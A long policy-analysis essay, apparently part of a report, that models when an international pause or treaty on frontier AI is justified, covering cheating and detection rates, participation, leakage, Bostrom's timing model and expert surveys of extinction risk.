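A treaty with more members has more potential cheaters. If each of n countries secretly cheats with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that none cheats is (1 − d)^n. The table assumes that d is 5% over the life of the treaty and that one successful cheater restores the whole risk. With timely detection, inspectors stop nine cheaters in ten, so each country's chance of cheating successfully falls to 0.5%. The thresholds are illustrative and equal the reference threshold of 2% divided by the chance that no cheater succeeds.

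| Countries that might cheat | No successful cheater, no detection | Same, with timely detection | Threshold, no detection | Threshold, with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 190 | 0.006% | 39% | none | 5.2% |

Most countries couldn't build a frontier system if they tried, so a treaty among 190 countries without detection is less hopeless than it looks on these numbers. If only five could, and each of the other 185 has a one in 10,000 chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of the 185 cheats is only 1.8%. The result is therefore close to that for five countries. Including the other 185 adds little risk and brings more chips and data centres under inspection.

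More countries can become capable during a treaty as methods improve. If the number reached 50, the chance of no successful cheater would fall to 8% without detection and 78% with it. A longer treaty also lowers this chance if each country has a 5% chance of cheating each year. Over ten years, a treaty with two members would have a 36% chance of no successful cheater, or 90% if inspectors stopped nine attempts in ten.

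The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because countries would often cheat for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers a cheap way to hide training. Each country cheats with a probability of about 49% if that happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. The average is still 5%, but the chance that none of the 190 countries cheats rises from nearly zero to 74%. The failures become larger, however, because about 93 countries cheat at once if the method appears, far more than inspectors could handle.

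If countries cheat because another country did, their behaviour is again connected, but the first violation is no less likely. When a single secret project is enough to cause a catastrophe, the later cheaters hardly change the result.

Inspections may also fail in every country at once. If the inspectors' methods have a 90% chance of catching everyone and a 10% chance of catching nobody, the treaty with 190 members has about a 90% chance of avoiding a successful cheater, rather than 39%. Negotiators would therefore learn more from asking what could defeat the inspectors everywhere than from counting how many countries have signed.

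### Waiting until enough countries have joined

A minimum-participation clause prevents a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including rich countries that produced at least 55% of all rich countries' 1990 emissions. Countries that ratify early don't have to restrict anything until enough others ratify. If a restriction works only when everyone takes part, a country that sees a 50% chance of the others joining needs a 4% risk of catastrophe to justify restricting AI first. With the clause, it needs only a 2% risk, though it may still worry about cheating.

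Getting nearly every country to join a treaty can take years. Kyoto took from 1997 to 2005 to come into force, and AI development would continue during such a wait. Suppose the total risk is 10%, spread evenly over ten years, and the cost also builds up evenly while the treaty is in force. Supporters can start now with 60% of the world's activity or wait until they have 90%. With no leakage or cheating, waiting is better if it takes less than about 3.3 years at k = 1, or 6.2 years at k = 2. At k = 5, the smaller coalition isn't worth its cost, so waiting is better however long it takes to reach 90%.

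These limits are probably too generous, because a later treaty would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as new training. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this would mean monitoring even small clusters that can run the model. *AI breakout time* adds that a country that cheats on a late pause needs less time to reach dangerous capabilities than one that cheats on an early pause, because today's models help researchers build the next ones.

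Requiring a long list of countries to join before a treaty takes effect also gives each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it and still isn't in force. An AI treaty could shorten the list to the United States, China and the main chip-supplying countries. The main text of Scher and colleagues' proposal doesn't include a minimum-participation clause. They would begin with the two leading powers and introduce the restrictions in stages, starting with measures that build trust.

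### Inspectors, sanctions and force

The cost of inspection depends more on the number of data centres and researchers than on the number of countries. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban, and propose interviewing some of these people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler system, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading labs with access to work logs and messages. This could start without new technology, but it would expose more secrets and couldn't find a lab nobody knew about.

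A treaty might also have to shut down legitimate computing. Article VII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require owners to switch off chips when inspectors couldn't rule out banned uses. This would add to the losses from the treaty even if every owner complied.

Enforcement against countries that stay out could do much more damage, because it might lead to war. Suppose the war would destroy 10% of what a catastrophe would. If the chance of war is 1%, the cost ratio rises from 1% to 1.1% and the reference threshold from 2% to 2.2%. If the chance is 10%, the threshold doubles to 4%. Sanctions may be enough against a small country that needs foreign chips, but the danger of war is greatest when the holdout is powerful. This is another reason both plans depend on American and Chinese consent.

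### If the treaty collapses

The computing power and software that accumulate during a pause, which Forethought calls "dry tinder", aren't always harmful. In the scenario in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during the pause but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, because the additional chips shorten the dangerous period. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because it keeps the developer at a model that is already dangerous.

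The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that doubling the speed of development only doubles the hazard per month. If it more than doubles the hazard, the stored chips could increase the total risk.

The next table gives illustrative calculations of how this would change the threshold. They assume that a collapse comes before the treaty has reduced any risk, and that the members have already given up the full 1%. If y is the chance of collapse and v is the share by which a collapse raises the original risk, the break-even probability is 1% / [0.5(1 − y) − vy].

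| Chance of collapse | Risk returns to its old level | Risk is 50% higher | Risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 3.3% | 10% | none |

The hardwired pause would limit this damage because its newer chips can't train frontier models. Once governments had retired the older chips, a country that left the agreement would first have to manufacture new training chips. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use, and they admit that a country might then break out quickly. They estimate that breaking out could take a decade or more if the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, but they chose the milder version to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

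A longer treaty gives researchers more time but also has more opportunities to collapse. In Gan's simulations of two countries, most of the benefit comes in the first two years. Scher and colleagues expect the safety problems to be harder. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The agreement they propose would let governments end the pause early if this view proved too pessimistic.

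### The nuclear precedent

Critics argue that a broad treaty restrains countries that were never going to cause trouble and fails to restrain the few that matter. The Washington Free Beacon cites the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which was ratified when there were five recognised nuclear powers. Four more countries have acquired the bomb since. According to the article, most American allies gave up the idea of acquiring it because the United States promised to defend them, so American power did more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

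India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it before its first nuclear test. An AI treaty with four such exceptions would fail if one determined country is enough to cause a catastrophe. The same record looks much better if the danger depends on how many countries have the technology.

The precedent also supports part of Scher and colleagues' plan. If security guarantees persuaded countries to give up nuclear weapons, the security benefits new members would get under the plan may matter more than the threat of sanctions. Scher and colleagues believe an American–Chinese coalition could attract nearly every other country and suppress dangerous projects in the rest. But neither the United States nor China could use such guarantees or threats to keep the other in the treaty.

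Eichengreen and his co-authors think the nuclear record shows that an agreement is worth trying. They respond to the argument about cheating by pointing out that countries deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that breaks the treaty for a short-term gain could lose more later. That is less reassuring if a country that cheats successfully gains permanent control, because the others may never get a chance to respond. Their stronger argument is that training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which gives inspectors time to find a violation before it succeeds.

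Another objection is that a government with the power to track chips and researchers could use it against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider superintelligence a greater one, because its development could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They would limit the inspectors' powers and put them under the control of several countries. A government that doubts those safeguards would have to include the risk of lasting repression in the treaty's expected losses. If it estimated that this risk added 1% of its stake to those losses, the reference threshold would double to 4%.

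## From one restrictor to nearly all: how far the required probability moves

The thresholds so far for companies, countries and treaties are hard to compare because they rest on different inputs. The general formula, p* = (c/r) × s/g^k, can put them on one scale if c/r stays at the reference 2%. Suppose a restrictor acting alone carries out 30% of the world's dangerous activity, and 30% of what it stops reappears elsewhere. A partial coalition has 60% of the activity, with 20% leakage and 10% cheating. A near-universal treaty covers 95%, with 5% leakage and 5% cheating. These are round numbers, not estimates, so the thresholds calculated from them are illustrative.

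| Who restricts | Activity stopped (g) | p*, k = 1 | p*, k = 2 | p*, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One restrictor alone | 21% | 2.9% | 13.6% | 65% |
| Partial coalition | 43% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 15% |
| Nearly every country | 86% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

Going from one restrictor to nearly all lowers the required probability by a factor of 1.3 if the curvature, k, is 1, and by a factor of 21 if k is 3. People who disagree about whether a country should act alone may therefore agree on every input except the curvature. Curvature matters much less for a near-universal treaty, whose threshold stays between 2.2% and 3.0%. The table leaves out strategic loss and any extra danger from relocated activity, which would mostly raise the thresholds in the first two rows.

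### Which curvature fits which danger

To interpret g^k, suppose k projects would each cause the catastrophe if they continued, and the restriction stops each with probability g, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of them is g^k. If there is one such project and nobody knows which it is, stopping half of the world's activity has a one-half chance of stopping it. If there are three, the chance of stopping them all is one-eighth.

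A curvature of 1 also suits harms that many people cause separately, such as AI-assisted fraud, because each unit of activity that stops removes its own share of the harm. Few harms of this kind would add up to a catastrophe, though.

If the danger comes from several independent projects, the curvature k depends on the total risk. Halving the activity halves the cumulative hazard. At a total risk of 10%, this removes 49% of the risk, so k is barely above 1. At 75%, it removes a third of the risk, and k is about 1.6. k reaches 2 at a total risk of about 89%, and 3 at about 98%.

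So someone who puts the total risk at 10% and expects it to come from independent accidents can't also argue that a lone pause is pointless. That argument holds only if catastrophe is nearly certain or the danger arises wherever the technology exists.

In that last case, k is roughly the number of projects that could get there, which may be much higher than 3. With ten such projects, the threshold for the near-universal treaty is 8.9%, and with twenty it is 41%. A treaty against this kind of danger has to keep the number of capable projects small, which is why proposals for such a treaty focus on chips.

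### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the partial coalition and changes a single input while holding the other two constant.

| Input | Range | p*, k = 1 | p*, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (s) | 0.3 to 0.95 | 2.8% throughout | 12.9% down to 4.1% |
| Leakage (ℓ) | 0 to 0.6 | 2.2% up to 5.6% | 4.1% up to 25.7% |
| Cheating (d) | 0 to 0.5 | 2.5% up to 5.0% | 5.2% up to 20.8% |

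At k = 2, halving participation doubles the threshold, but halving the share of stopped activity that stays stopped quadruples it. As at k = 1, this is because low participation reduces the cost along with the benefit, while leakage and cheating reduce only the benefit.

Leakage has the widest range in the table partly because the table includes a very bad value for it, 0.6. Near the coalition's starting point, the three inputs matter about equally. Raising participation by 10 percentage points lowers the threshold from 6.4% to 5.5%, cutting leakage by 10 points lowers it to 5.1%, and eliminating the 10% cheating rate lowers it to 5.2%. Negotiators there should pursue whichever improvement is easiest to get.

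Raising participation to 95% with the same leakage and cheating gives a threshold of 4.1%. The threshold for the near-universal treaty is lower, at 2.6%, because less leakage and cheating are assumed for it. Leakage tends to fall as participation rises, as in the climate models, but reducing cheating would require better inspection.

### Going first in the hope that others follow

When k is 3, the threshold is 65% if the restrictor stays alone, which seems to rule out unilateral restraint. But some of its supporters see it as a first step. Suppose there is some chance that nearly all the others follow, and that otherwise nobody does. If they follow, the bottom row of the first table applies.

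| Chance that nearly all follow | p*, k = 1 | p*, k = 2 | p*, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 13.6% | 65% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

A 5% chance of being followed cuts the required probability of catastrophe at k = 3 from 65% to about 16%, and a 20% chance cuts it to about 6%. Each figure comes from averaging the costs and benefits separately over the possible outcomes, then dividing the average cost by the average benefit. With a 5% chance, the average of g³ is 0.95 × 0.0093 + 0.05 × 0.630, or 0.0403. The average share of activity that bears the cost is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.3325. The threshold is 2% × 0.3325/0.0403.

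Averaging the two thresholds instead would give 62%, and averaging the coverage before cubing it would give 47%. Both are wrong because they give too little weight to the outcome in which the others follow. Averaging the thresholds weights that outcome by its 5% probability, but it accounts for 78% of the expected benefit and 14% of the expected cost.

The restrictor can claim credit only for followers it would not otherwise have had. If the others had a 15% chance of restricting AI anyway, and going first raises this to 20%, the threshold at k = 3 is about 15%, not 6.4%.

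The first mover can lower the threshold a great deal by setting a deadline for others to join. Suppose it gives up if nobody has joined after a tenth of the planned period, in which case it bears a tenth of the cost and gets a tenth of the small benefit. With a 5% chance of being followed, the threshold falls from 16.5% to 4.7%. This works only if the others can decide that quickly.

The first step could also provoke rivals to speed up. If it has a 5% chance of being followed, it removes on average only about 2% of the original risk at k = 3. A 20% chance that rivals speed up in response and raise the total risk by 10% would cancel that reduction.

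Nobody has measured how likely others are to follow whoever restricts AI first, and the promises that AI companies have copied from each other so far require them to give up much less than a pause would.

### When the curvature itself is uncertain

The averaging rule also applies to a government that doesn't know k. The threshold for acting alone is 2.9% if k is 1 and 65% if k is 3. If the government thinks these values of k are equally likely, its threshold is 5.5%, far below the 34% average of the two thresholds. A lone restriction achieves so much more when k is 1 that this case supplies nearly all of the expected benefit. With the same uncertainty, the threshold is 4.7% for the coalition and 2.6% for the near-universal treaty.

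These figures assume that the catastrophe is equally likely whatever k is. That may not be true, because a technology that is lethal wherever it exists is probably more dangerous overall. Suppose the risk is 2% if k is 1 and 30% if k is 3. The average risk is then 16%, well above 5.5%, but acting alone still fails the test because it lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about 0.17 percentage points on average and gives up 0.3% of the stake. Most of the risk comes from the case where k is 3, in which a lone restriction can do almost nothing. A government therefore has to multiply risk by effectiveness within each case before averaging.

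### If the stakes are astronomical

So far, the loss in a catastrophe has mostly meant the lives of people alive today. Someone who also counts all future generations may think that loss would be thousands or billions of times larger, while the loss from the restriction stays roughly the same.

If the stakes are a thousand times higher, the cost ratio c falls from 1% to 0.001%, and every threshold falls with it, including the threshold for acting alone, which drops from 65% to 0.065%. As the stakes grow further, the threshold approaches zero, and the only remaining question about a restriction is whether it lowers or raises the total risk.

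Some supporters of a long pause make this argument with round numbers. They assume a 50% chance that superintelligence goes well if it arrives by 2034, and a 70% chance if the world waits until 2100. They value a good outcome at $10²⁶, which the 66-year delay reduces by $10²⁴. A bad outcome loses $10¹⁸, too little to affect the result. Waiting is then worth about $7 × 10²⁵ and rushing $5 × 10²⁵.

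The delay in this example reduces the value of a good outcome by 1%, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by only about half a percentage point, far less than the assumed 20. The assumption that superintelligence still arrives in 2100 is more doubtful. If there is more than about a 28% chance that it never does, because the ban becomes permanent or civilisation collapses for some other reason, rushing has the higher expected value.

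Very high stakes magnify the side effects of a restriction as much as its benefits. If permanent stagnation loses about as much as a catastrophe, a pause that cut AI risk by 0.2 percentage points but raised the risk of stagnation by 0.3 points would be a mistake even if it were free. A rule that raised global risk, as the risk ceiling did in Gan's two-country simulations, would be worse still. Very high stakes therefore remove the objection that a restriction is too expensive, but they make it much more important to know that it works.

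### The cost of delay to people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches very different conclusions by counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

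If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching gives a longer expected life when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when the probability of extinction, p, is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

Few proposals would ban superintelligence for ever, so his timing model is more relevant. In it, safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people keep dying at the current rate of one in 40. Each year of waiting costs about 2.4% of the stake, more than twice the reference cost of 1%. Let m₀ be the present death rate of 1/40 a year, m₁ the later rate of 1/1,400, and λ the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom's formula for the best delay implies that waiting is worthwhile only if

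p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

If the risk falls by 20% a year, λ is 0.223 and the break-even probability is 0.0243/0.248, or 9.8%. The table applies his formulas to several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk needed to justify any delay | Best delay at 10% risk | Best delay at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | about 1 month | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
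| 90% | 1.0% | 1 year | 1.7 years |

Rapid progress makes a delay easier to justify but also means that the world doesn't have to wait long. The model therefore supports a short pause at fairly low levels of risk if researchers use the time well, but not a wait until 2100. With the smaller gain in life expectancy, from 40 years to 60, the 9.8% threshold would fall to 3.4%.

Bostrom also finds that valuing distant years less makes longer delays worthwhile, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that impatience favours an earlier launch. He finds that giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor shortens the best delay, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

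Bostrom expects the most useful pause to come late, once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence and can test it directly. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan's two-country simulations support an early pause instead. The two conclusions differ mainly because in Bostrom's model all the danger comes at launch and no rival can catch up during a late delay.

Participation also affects Bostrom's cost. If one developer waits and a competitor launches on schedule, the new medicine arrives on time and nobody dies because of the pause. Suppose both the catastrophe and the medicine come from whichever project finishes first. A restriction then delays the benefits only if it also delays the danger, so both effects shrink in proportion to g^k, and the threshold for the world stays at c/r for any number of participants. The high thresholds for acting alone at k = 3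 come from losses that a restrictor suffers even when the technology arrives on schedule, such as lost revenue.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm besides delaying benefits, including relocation, cheating and the build-up of chips and software. He warns that an exemption for national security could shift AI work to the military, and that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

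He thinks a pause by a leading developer that uses up its own lead would cause the fewest of these problems, since it ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that the lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and a strictly enforced international ban could become permanent because development could not continue anywhere else.

In Bostrom's account, some dangers of a pause grow as participation rises, even though the thresholds in the first table fall. On his numbers, a permanent ban would forfeit about 97% of the stake. At k = 2, an extra 1.5% chance of such a ban would raise the near-universal treaty's threshold from 2.6% to the coalition's 6.4%. A treaty with a believable way to end the restrictions would avoid much of this expected loss.

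### What experts say the probability is

The largest source of estimates is the AI Impacts survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest round, which collected answers in December 2024, was published in September 2026. The median probability given for human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, and a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%. These estimates include futures in which people survive but lose control.

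A government that treats this spread of answers as its own uncertainty should use the mean rather than the median. The choice matters for two thresholds in the first table, those for one restrictor at k = 2 (13.6%) and for the coalition at k = 3 (15%), because they are above the median but below the mean.

There are several reasons to distrust the survey. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many questions assumed the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey assigns different wordings at random. This is a good check on the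 details of the wording, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint, which applies to every version.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its expert panel about a more specific event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median probability by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030. By 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. A restriction that slows AI could therefore reduce the probability from the higher figure towards the lower one, although the panel didn't estimate the effect of any policy.

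The institute's definition requires fewer deaths than extinction but excludes a loss of control that kills few people. If the catastrophe killed exactly 10% of the population, it would destroy a tenth as much as extinction. A restriction with the same cost would then have a cost ratio of 10%, and the reference threshold would be 20%. The right threshold for the panel's forecasts is between 2% and 20%, depending on how many of the catastrophes the panelists have in mind would kill nearly everyone.

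The mismatch is much larger in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, or 5 if governments and companies take practical precautions. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A restriction as harmful as losing 1% of the world's population would do about 80 times as much harm as a million deaths. Even a certain catastrophe of that size could not justify it, so these percentages are not comparable with the thresholds calculated above.

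Individual estimates are often higher, with definitions that vary just as much:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).
- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports.
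- *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave about 50% for extinction without a time limit. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.
- Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Sweden gave 60–80% for extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, in a newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Others in the poll called the risk low or said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

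Williams's figure suits the formula because it is conditional on no restriction. An unconditional estimate may already include some chance that governments step in, which would make it too low for the formula. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Gan makes a similar point when he treats this as a cautious figure for development at full speed.

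Asking AI models for a second opinion doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the survey's question and warned that their answers probably echo published polls of experts.

The next table compares a range of estimates with the nine thresholds in the first table, ignoring the differences in definition.

| Probability of catastrophe | Passes at k = 1 | Passes at k = 2 | Passes at k = 3 |
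|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (panel median, slow progress) | none | none | none |
| 5% (survey median, 2023) | all three | near-universal | near-universal |
| 10% (latest survey median) | all three | coalition, near-universal | near-universal |
| 18.3% (latest survey mean) | all three | all three | coalition, near-universal |
| 70% (Williams) | all three | all three | all three |

A near-universal treaty would be justified at every estimate in the table except the lowest, which falls just short of the required probability. Acting alone at k = 3 would be justified only at the highest estimate, but a 5% chance that others would follow would be enough to justify it at the survey mean too.

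The researchers who gave these probabilities disagree about whether AI development should slow down. Portfolio reports that 34% said a slower global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Some of those who prefer a faster pace may think the risk is low. Others may accept a risk of 10% but expect that slowing down would sacrifice too much, or that the wrong people would keep developing AI.
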